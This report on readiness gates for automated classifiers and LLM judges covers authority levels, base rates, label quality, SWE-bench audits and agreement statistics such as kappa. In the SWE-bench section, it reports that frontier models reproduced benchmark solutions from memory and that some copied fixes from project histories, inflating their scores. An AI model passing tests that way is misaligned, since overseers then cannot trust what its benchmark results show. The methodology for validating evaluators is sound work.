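# Readiness gates for automated classifiers used in oversight decisions

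## What a readiness gate is and which decisions it guards

A readiness gate is a set of tests that an automated classifier must pass before its outputs may affect a decision, together with a named party who decides whether it has passed. Most of the decisions are ones that people used to make unaided, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules, whether a patient is likely to get worse, or whether a new version of an AI system is fit to release. Software now does part of that work in all three fields, but it makes mistakes too, and they usually look just like correct outputs.

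In this report, "classifier" means any automated system that assigns a label or score to an item. Meta (2022) describes a content moderation model that predicts whether a post is hate speech, or violent and graphic. A separate enforcement system acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to human reviewers, so the company can change how much effect a prediction has without changing the model.

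A monitor is a classifier that runs on live activity and raises flags. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a medical monitor that sorted patients in five emergency departments by their risk of deterioration from COVID-19. A judge is a classifier, usually a large language model (LLM), that grades the output of another AI system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines "LLM-as-a-judge" as using LLMs as graders in place of humans. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores whether a company chatbot's answer keeps to the documents the chatbot retrieved.

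Each field has its own gates. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits the company to comparing an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the system enforces anything. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes how the hospital group Duke Health runs clinical algorithms through four phases with checkpoints. In AI evaluation, Zeloni and colleagues use an outer gate to decide whether a client's chatbot goes into use. The inner gate is the readiness gate proper. It requires the judge to be validated against human labels in each new domain before its scores count towards that decision.

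A classifier can return correctly formatted verdicts and still judge poorly. On a public benchmark, a small, older OpenAI model formatted every verdict correctly but ranked a well-supported answer above an unsupported one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger GPT-4o did so about 78% of the time. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* makes a similar point about medicine, where its gates are meant to stop people from mistaking a technically attractive result for clinical readiness.

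At Duke, a committee decides whether a classifier has passed the gate. *AEGIS*, a framework for medical AI that keeps changing after release, uses numerical thresholds instead, and it allows outcomes between approval and rejection, such as conditional approval or referral to clinicians. Decisions based on thresholds are easier to check afterwards, but a committee can notice a problem that no threshold covers.

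### Four levels of authority

How strict the gate should be depends on how the output will be used. At the lowest level, the output goes into a record and nobody acts on it. The COVID-19 tool started this way. It ran hidden from clinicians from 25 November 2020, and the first emergency department could see its risk levels on 8 December. A wrong output does very little harm at this level, so the classifier needs little supporting evidence to begin.

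At the second level, a person handling the case sees the output as advice. An error does harm only if that person goes along with it, but this safeguard is often weak. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, treats this weakness as a reason for regulation. It defines automation bias as people's propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes both more likely. The FDA therefore does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, and software that gives such advice remains a regulated medical device. Evidence for an advisory classifier has to cover how often the advice is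 right and what people do with it.

The third level is the review queue, where the classifier's output determines which cases a human looks at and in what order. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes software that ranks content so that reviewers first see posts that could lead to offline harm or are spreading fast. Reviewers can still dismiss a false flag, but they may never see a harmful post that the classifier missed or ranked too low. When a classifier only advises, by contrast, a person examines the case even if the classifier misses the problem. Testers of a review-queue classifier therefore need good evidence about missed cases, which are harder to find than false alarms.

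At the fourth level, the system acts on the output automatically, so a mistake affects someone before any human has reviewed it. That person's only remedy, if there is one, is an appeal. The number of decisions adds to the problem. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which online platforms report their moderation decisions under EU law, shows about 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days. Of these, 43% were fully automated, or roughly nine million a day. The Commission's *API and Schema* for these reports has separate fields for whether software detected the content and whether software decided what to do about it. The second field can take the value "partially".

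*CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy in the American Medical Association's billing codes for doctors, with revisions accepted in May 2026, splits the top level further, into three grades of "autonomous" software. Grade I software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a treatment, which a physician accepts or rejects, so its authority is still advisory. Grade II software leaves a reasonable opportunity to cancel its action before it happens. Grade III software starts an action that continues unless a physician steps in.

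The taxonomy also bases the evidence required on the software's role. If software turns patient data into a new score without interpreting it, the developer should show that the score is equivalent to a measure already in clinical use or, if none exists, that it affects how doctors manage patients. Recommendations for a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment need demonstrated validity and clinical utility. Zeloni and colleagues apply the same idea to judges. At first, a failure on a judge's score can normally only send a case to human review. It can block a release once the judge's agreement with human labels is high enough and the uncertainty around that figure is narrow enough. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) more cautiously recommends judges mainly for screening and catching regressions, and advises against using one as the final certifier of a high-stakes decision.

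In practice, one classifier can have different levels of authority for different outputs. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has a category for software that is only "conditionally" autonomous. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) gives the example of software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The clinician reviews the findings the software sends, but when the software misses a patient's disease, the result is an automatic decision to do nothing. A developer should probably determine the level of authority for each possible output, including the absence of a flag, and base the evidence requirements on the highest level.

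The stakes of a decision matter as well as the software's authority over it. An earlier IMDRF scheme, which appears in FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, rates software from I to IV by what its output is used for and how serious the condition is. For a critical condition, software that informs care is in category II, software that drives care is in III, and software that treats or diagnoses is in IV. Software that treats or diagnoses a non-serious condition is also in category II, so software that only informs care can need as much caution as software that treats or diagnoses if the condition it addresses is critical.

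### Errors and base rates

A classifier that either flags an item or leaves it alone has four possible outcomes. It can flag a true case (a true positive) or a harmless item (a false positive), and it can pass over a harmless item (a true negative) or a true case (a false negative). Three rates follow from the counts:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ all true cases
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all harmless items
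- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged items

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, 1,000 of which break its rules, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 8.7%. More than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the classifier handles 99% of harmless posts correctly, because harmless posts outnumber the others by 999 to 1. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this classifier gets about 99.0% of posts right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right.

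With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate (the share of true cases among all items), the general formula is:

precision = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 106 posts, instead of 9,990. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. Even at 0.1%, precision would be only 49%. The platform could lower the false positive rate by raising the operating point, the score above which the output triggers an action, but that usually reduces sensitivity too.

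Whether a precision of 8.7% is acceptable depends on how much authority the classifier has. If it feeds a review queue, staff read between eleven and twelve posts for every violation they find, which a platform with enough reviewers might accept. If it deletes posts automatically, it takes down 9,990 permitted posts to remove 950 violations. If it advises clinicians, the limit is their attention, and *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* proposes that hospitals set an alert budget before deployment, such as an expected number of alerts per clinician per shift.

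Test sets can hide all of this because developers often enrich them with true cases, which would be almost absent from a random sample. Zeloni and colleagues require the rarer class to make up at least 30% of the labelled set and want 100 or more items for a validation that will support decisions. On a set of 100 items with 30 true cases, the classifier in the example would have an expected precision of nearly 98%. A set that small also could not establish the false positive rate that automatic deletion needs, because a classifier with an actual rate of 1% would make no false flags on the 70 harmless items about half the time. These limits are not a fault in a test of chatbot answers, where failures may be common, but they would be a serious one if a platform used the result to forecast performance on its live traffic.

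### Better, or no worse

A classifier's error rate is not enough to decide whether it should replace an existing method, because the existing method makes errors too. A new method is non-inferior if the evidence shows that it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the testers set beforehand. If human reviewers catch 90% of violations and the margin is two percentage points, the classifier passes only if the data rule out a catch rate below 88%.

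Meta, which is moving enforcement towards AI in phases, promises to apply the stricter test of superiority, which requires the new system to consistently beat the current ones. Zeloni and colleagues compare two versions of a chatbot with a test that is looser than either superiority or conventional non-inferiority. By default, it sends the new version to human review if there is at least a 50% chance that its pass rate is more than three points below the old version's, and blocks it at 80%. Below 50%, this part of the gate lets the new version through, whereas a conventional non-inferiority test would require that chance to be no more than a few per cent. When they simulated a real regression, their decision-grade settings still promoted the worse version 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate. Passing the gate therefore doesn't establish that the new version is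 no worse than the old one.

### The order of tests

A full gate runs roughly from cheap to risky, with work on stored data first and live cases later. The order varies between fields, but a reasonable version goes like this:

1. People settle what counts as a right answer and produce the reference labels. *From model failure to system harm*, on healthcare AI, puts this before training even begins, since a model can do well on ordinary measures while predicting a biased stand-in for what doctors care about.
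2. Testers measure agreement with human raters, correcting for the agreement that the raters' labelling rates alone would produce.
3. They set limits on each kind of error, and an operating point that keeps within them.
4. Experts label a held-out sample, which the developers have not used to build or tune the classifier.
5. The classifier runs on live cases in a silent trial, while nobody acts on its outputs.
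6. An outside body gives its approval where the law demands it, which for medical devices can mean before the product goes on the market.
7. The operator hands over authority in stages. For clinical software, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a pilot in the normal workflow and then a study of patient outcomes against a concurrent comparison group.
8. The operator watches for drift, meaning changes in the cases or in the classifier that make the earlier results unreliable, and suspends the system if performance leaves the limits or the inputs it needs go missing.

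A change to the classifier can send it back to an earlier step. Zeloni and colleagues tie each validation report to one exact combination of model, grading instructions and threshold. If the firm switches to another version of the judge model, the report lapses and validation starts again.

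## The reference labels a classifier is tested against

Testers measure a classifier by comparing its outputs with reference labels, so a wrong label can make a correct output look like a mistake or hide a real mistake. When true cases are rare, a small share of wrong labels can greatly distort the result. Suppose the raters for the platform with 1,000,000 posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, find all 1,000 but also mark 1% of the harmless posts as violations. The labels then include 10,990 violations. A perfect classifier would flag only the 1,000 real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be about 9%.

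### Where labels come from

The cheapest label comes from one rater who looks at an item once. It reflects both the rater's interpretation of the rules and any careless mistakes, and nobody can tell the two apart afterwards.

A majority vote removes many of individual raters' slips. If three raters each get 10% of items wrong, independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three learned the same mistaken reading of a rule in training, the majority label will repeat the mistake. Voting also discards information, since a 2–1 label looks the same as a 3–0 label unless the testers keep the individual votes.

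Some testers ask a senior expert to decide the label when raters disagree. This brings in more knowledge, but it also replaces a disagreement that may have been reasonable with one person's view. The expert never sees items that the raters agreed on but labeled incorrectly.

In medicine, a later outcome can show whether a classification was correct. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area on a mammogram was cancer, but doctors only take biopsies when they already suspect cancer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and radiologists send 8 of the 10 for biopsy. Judged by biopsies alone, the radiologists caught 8 out of 8 cancers. If one of the two missed cancers causes symptoms before the next screening, the result becomes 8 out of 9, which is still higher than the true 8 out of 10. Cancers found between screenings are imperfect labels too, because some of them grew after the scan and no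 radiologist could have seen them. With alerts about deteriorating patients, treatment can change the outcome. If a doctor acts on a correct alert and the patient recovers, the record shows a false alarm.

Finally, the label can come from an automatic check, such as a software test suite, which runs a piece of code and checks whether it does what it should. Automatic checks take little effort to run and are usually repeatable, but they cover only what their author thought to test, and they may require details that don't matter.

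### When qualified people disagree

More raters, or more careful ones, will reduce disagreement that comes from carelessness but won't remove disagreement about items on which the rules allow more than one answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of the latter. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

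Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how such items affect the testing of judges. Testers usually rely on forced choice, where each rater must pick a single answer. The alternative is a response set, where raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The researchers set out the theory in an earlier version of the paper (2025), *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. For each item, it connects what raters really think to the labels that testers see:

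*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

Here *θ* gives the share of raters who would find each set of answers reasonable if they worked carefully. The matrix *E* holds the probabilities of careless errors, and *F* holds the probabilities of picking each single answer when several seem reasonable. *O* is the resulting distribution of single answers, which is normally all the testers have. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no careless errors, testers can recover *θ* from *O* only when the question is fully specified. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

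A made-up example shows what forced choice hides. Assume that raters who find both answers reasonable pick "toxic" half the time.

| Share of raters | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "toxic" reasonable | 40% | 10% |
| Find only "not toxic" reasonable | 60% | 30% |
| Find both reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| Pick "toxic" under forced choice | 40% | 40% |
| Accept "toxic" in a response set | 40% | 70% |

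Posts A and B have identical forced-choice labels, but a platform that removes any post at least half of raters would accept as toxic should remove B and keep A.

Forced choice can also make the wrong judge score best. Suppose people pick "not toxic" whenever both answers seem reasonable, while one judge picks "toxic" in those cases. That judge could assess every post exactly as people do and still disagree with their label on all of those posts. A judge that assesses posts less well, but also picks "not toxic" when both answers seem reasonable, could score higher.

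To test this on real data, the researchers used Civil Comments, a public set of online comments with human toxicity ratings, and five commercial models as judges. The available data do not separate ratings of "not toxic" from ratings of "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic". They measured how often each judge would make the same allow-or-suppress decision as the human population. With the assumed share at 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, matching the human decision on 61% to 68% of comments. At 30%, Mistral Small matched it on 84% and Sonnet on 55%, but the standard method, agreement with the majority label, still selected Sonnet, which was about 34% worse. The published version extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that standard validation can select a judge up to 31%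 worse than the one selected using response sets.

Mistral Small's match with human decisions on toxicity rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share went from zero to 40%. One would expect this if it called nearly every comment toxic, so the result is not really evidence that it is a good moderator. But the ranking of the judges still depended on a fact about the raters that could not be inferred from the forced-choice labels.

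In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, careless errors had less effect on which judge won than forced choice did, even at a 30% error rate, because every judge faced the same noisy labels. But the errors distorted estimates of how common toxicity was. They probably matter more to a readiness gate than to a ranking, since a gate usually compares one classifier with a fixed threshold. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change the researchers tried. On 30% of the simulated items, a label based on one rating led to a different allow-or-suppress decision from the whole population's. A fully specified question with one rating did as well as an underspecified question with three, so careful wording can save a lot of labelling.

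A vague policy also limits how well any classifier can score. If the rules leave a share *u* of items open, and a share *m* of raters choose the more popular answer on those items, then the highest agreement a classifier can expect with a randomly chosen rater is:

ceiling = 1 − *u*(1 − *m*)

If the policy leaves the answer open on 20% of items and raters split evenly on them, a classifier can be expected to match at most 90% of the labels. A platform that required 95% would reject classifiers because of a fault in its own policy. More training could raise agreement above 90% only by teaching the classifier the habits of particular raters. To fix the problem, the platform would have to write a clearer rule or accept either answer on the open items.

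### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Its labels were automatic, and people had checked them with some care. AI companies widely used it to measure how well their models could repair real software. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a change without seeing the tests.

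OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that two kinds of test decide whether a proposed code change counts as correct. Some fail on the old code and pass once the original programmer's fix is in place. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change hasn't broken unrelated features. The change must pass all of them. The tests are in effect a classifier that sorts code into right and wrong. If a company validated an automated code grader against them, it would build the tests' errors into its readiness gate.

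*SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 93 software developers took part in the human checking. Three people checked whether each task had a clear description and fair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 of the 1,699 tasks reviewed. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were faulty.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests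 rejected working solutions because they required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

One task was to improve how a diagram tool handled Python type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked for all three even though the description covered only one.

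The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the scores that models had reached. There may be more flaws among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. The audit was also one-sided, because it covered tasks that a model often failed, and those are less likely to have tests that let wrong code through.

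OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over as many as 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions word for word, evidently because it had seen them in training. The flawed tests increased the advantage this gave the models. One task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the parameter was introduced around Django version 4.1. A model that had memorized the project's history could pass such a task, while an equally skilled model that had not would probably fail.

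OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited. The best pass rate on the public set of 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because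 some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass a fair test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the people who look after it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, and they could accept it or ask for revisions.

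The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style and project conventions, but others were for code that broke something else or did not solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after feedback, so the result is better evidence about the test labels than about what the models could eventually deliver.

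METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. This result is hard to fully reconcile with OpenAI's audit. METR's sample was small, and OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. The two groups also used different standards. If a narrow test rejects a working change and a maintainer also refuses it, METR's measure counts the test as right.

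Cognition, which sells a coding agent, designed the FrontierCode benchmark so that its labels would reflect the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote essential criteria that a change must meet before they would accept it, and lesser criteria for quality. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. To check the criteria, each maintainer tried to pass with deliberately bad code, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether it failed.

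Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria than the previous version. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the accepted fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, against 54.6% on the previous version. These scores are weighted averages of criteria, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

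OpenAI counts tests that enforce unstated requirements as broken, while Cognition deliberately tests whether a model can work out what a maintainer wants. But both say that a requirement should be one a programmer could reasonably infer from the instructions and the existing code. Individual cases are still arguable. For example, one FrontierCode task rejects a change because it sends later lines of a warning directly to the error output instead of through a new logging function. The program behaves the same either way, but the rejected version could break if someone later changed the function. Cognition also uses a language model to grade some criteria, so part of the reference label comes from a judge that itself needs validation.

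### Keeping a test set clean

Raters should label items before they see the classifier's output. If they see it first, automation bias can pull their labels towards it, and the classifier will appear more accurate than it is. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers make their own judgement before they read the automated analysis. METR hid the author of each change from the maintainers but told them that the changes had passed an automated grader, which may have made the maintainers more lenient.

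Developers also have to keep the test items out of training and tuning. If they adjust a prompt or an operating point after looking at the classifier's errors on the test set, they fit the classifier to those items, including any with wrong labels. Public items can also get into training data by accident. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter a file out of training data. Epoch AI cuts off network access during its tests and deletes the later history of each project, where a model could find the answer. Cognition keeps its tasks private, but this prevents outsiders from auditing the labels as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* tags Cognition's benchmark "Not enough info".

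The test items should come from the setting where the classifier will work. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks, and more than half of them moved four or more places between rankings. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Some of that movement is noise, because MT-Bench scores are so close that a tiny difference shifts a judge several places. Still, a company that chose its judge from the wrong ranking could easily end up with a poor one. Accidental patterns in a test set can also inflate scores. In RewardBench, the third benchmark, the correct answer originally always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100% if Norman and colleagues had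 not randomised the order.

A test set needs enough hard cases to separate a good classifier from a mediocre one. It is better to keep the items on which raters disagreed, and record every answer that qualified raters accept, than to drop them because their labels seem unreliable. Dropping them raises the score by removing borderline cases that the classifier will meet in use. Hard items also deserve the most careful labelling, because when a strong classifier keeps failing an item, the label may well be wrong.

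## How much agreement with humans is enough

Once testers have reference labels, they can measure raw agreement, the share of cases where a classifier gives the same label as a person. Like overall accuracy, raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a classifier each read the same 1,000 chatbot answers and each flag 50 as harmful, but only 20 answers are on both lists. They agree on 94% of the answers, even though the classifier did not flag 30 of the 50 that the person flagged.

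| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Human passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human agree on 940 answers, or 94%, even though the judge missed 30 of the 50 that the human flagged. Nearly all of the agreement is on harmless answers that neither flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes away the agreement that two raters would reach if they kept their own labelling rates but assigned the labels at random. With *o* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement expected by chance:

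kappa = (*o* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

In the example, each rater flags 5% of answers. By chance, they would both flag an answer 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so *e* is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that never flagged anything would have a raw agreement of 95%, higher than this judge's 94%, but a kappa of zero.

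Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. Here the raters disagree on 6% of answers and shuffled labels would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.37. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also treat the difference between four and five stars as a smaller disagreement than the difference between one and five.

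Kappa depends on the share of true cases in the test set. Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, measured against one human's labels. Its kappa is 0.85 if half the test items are true cases, 0.61 if 5% are, and 0.25 if 1% are. The classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same each time, so a required kappa means little unless the gate also fixes the share of true cases.

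### Bands and rules of thumb

Researchers often describe a kappa value in words, using bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors assess broken shoulders, uses these bands but acknowledges that they are arbitrary. Other authors attach different words to nearly the same ranges. *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)* follows a scheme by Altman, and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of "Sysmex UN2000 detection"*, a statistical commentary on a laboratory test, describes a stricter one by McHugh. The boundaries below are rounded because the schemes sometimes differ by a hundredth.

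| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Moderate |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | Almost perfect | Very good | Strong |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Very good | Almost perfect |

The classifier above had a kappa of 0.61 but agreed with the human on about 95% of items. According to the commentary, McHugh objected to calling 61% agreement "substantial" because an error rate of about 40% would be serious in a clinical laboratory. That concern is reasonable, but the argument depends on reading kappa as raw agreement.

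Rules of thumb for raw agreement also vary. The commentary reports that many sources recommend at least 80%, while the clubfoot study counted anything above 75% as good. *Relationship between animal-based on-farm indicators and meat inspection data in pigs* used 90% for acceptable agreement and 95% for good, but stated that each study has to set its own thresholds. On the 1,000 chatbot answers, a program that never flagged anything would meet all of these standards. For kappa, *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* mentions a proposed minimum of 0.40 for tests in clinical use. These numbers are conventions, and none depends on how much harm a wrong label would do.

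### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks and compared their raw agreement with kappa. They collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts could call two answers a tie, the judges matched the experts' choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

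Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 85% and its kappa of 0.51, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Random guessing among three equally common labels would be right a third of the time, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap most likely arises because raw agreement excludes the items that experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Picking a winner in a tied pair would then lower a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. On RewardBench, where one answer is always the right one, chance accounts for nearly the whole gap. The team's advice to treat kappa as the main figure is still sound, but a gate should calculate both measures on the same items.

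The results also show that a fixed threshold works poorly across benchmarks. A required kappa of 0.6 would reject all 21 judges on MT-Bench, accept 10 on JudgeBench and accept all 21 on RewardBench. Human experts might also fail on MT-Bench. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) used a 120-item subset of MT-Bench on which pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The subset is small, but it suggests that the better judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

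A judge can also be almost perfectly consistent and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Norman and colleagues ran the same items several times at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but it favoured one of the two answer positions by about 69% to 31%, even though every answer appeared in both positions. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem.

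The order of the answers mattered more on difficult items. Swapping the two answers changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items, and changed GPT-4o-mini's on 38% of JudgeBench items. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder benchmark. Bias towards longer answers was tiny for all 21 judges, though the team tried only one set of grading instructions. A gate that uses paired comparisons should run every pair in both orders, since repeating a pair in the same order cannot reveal position bias.

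### Human agreement as the yardstick

Testers can measure how well people agree with each other on the same items and hold the judge to that standard instead of a fixed threshold. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) did this for 54 models in *Judge's Verdict*. Three annotators and the models compared each of 1,994 chatbot answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. Correlation is not enough, because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 too low can correlate very well with people while almost never giving the same score. The second step therefore used kappa:

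*z* = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − average kappa between annotators) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between annotators

Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if *z* was between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Another four scored above 1, which means they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Such a judge may be more reliable than a person, or it may be oversimplifying difficult cases.

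The paper gives the average kappa between annotators as 0.801, but its *z* scores imply about 0.78, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 received a *z* of −0.04. The scores also imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.02, so a few hundredths of kappa can decide whether a judge passes. This is a fragile basis for a decision, because the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. If one annotator is careless, the average falls and the standard deviation probably rises, and both changes make it easier for the judge to pass. The cut-off of one standard deviation is also a choice. With half a standard deviation, 18 models would have reached the top tier instead of 27.

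Mixtral 8x22B, the model with the highest *z*, had the lowest kappa of all 21 judges on JudgeBench. The tasks differed in that Han and colleagues gave the judge a reference answer to compare with, while a JudgeBench judge has to determine which answer is correct without one. Mixtral had also written some of the answers in Han and colleagues' data. Either way, its high score on one task would have been a poor reason to trust it with the other.

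### Holding out one annotator at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test, from Calderon and colleagues, tests whether a judge represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. The authors recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items. For categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", it works like this:

1. The testers set one annotator aside. On each item, they check whether the judge or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators.
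2. They calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. They run a statistical test of whether the judge's share is greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, *ε*.
4. They repeat this for every annotator and correct for having run several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeded, and it has to be at least 0.5.

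Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better on 12, the annotator does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the shares are 82% for the judge and 88% for the annotator. The judge wins with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1. A judge can therefore "win" against an annotator who agrees with the group more often than it does.

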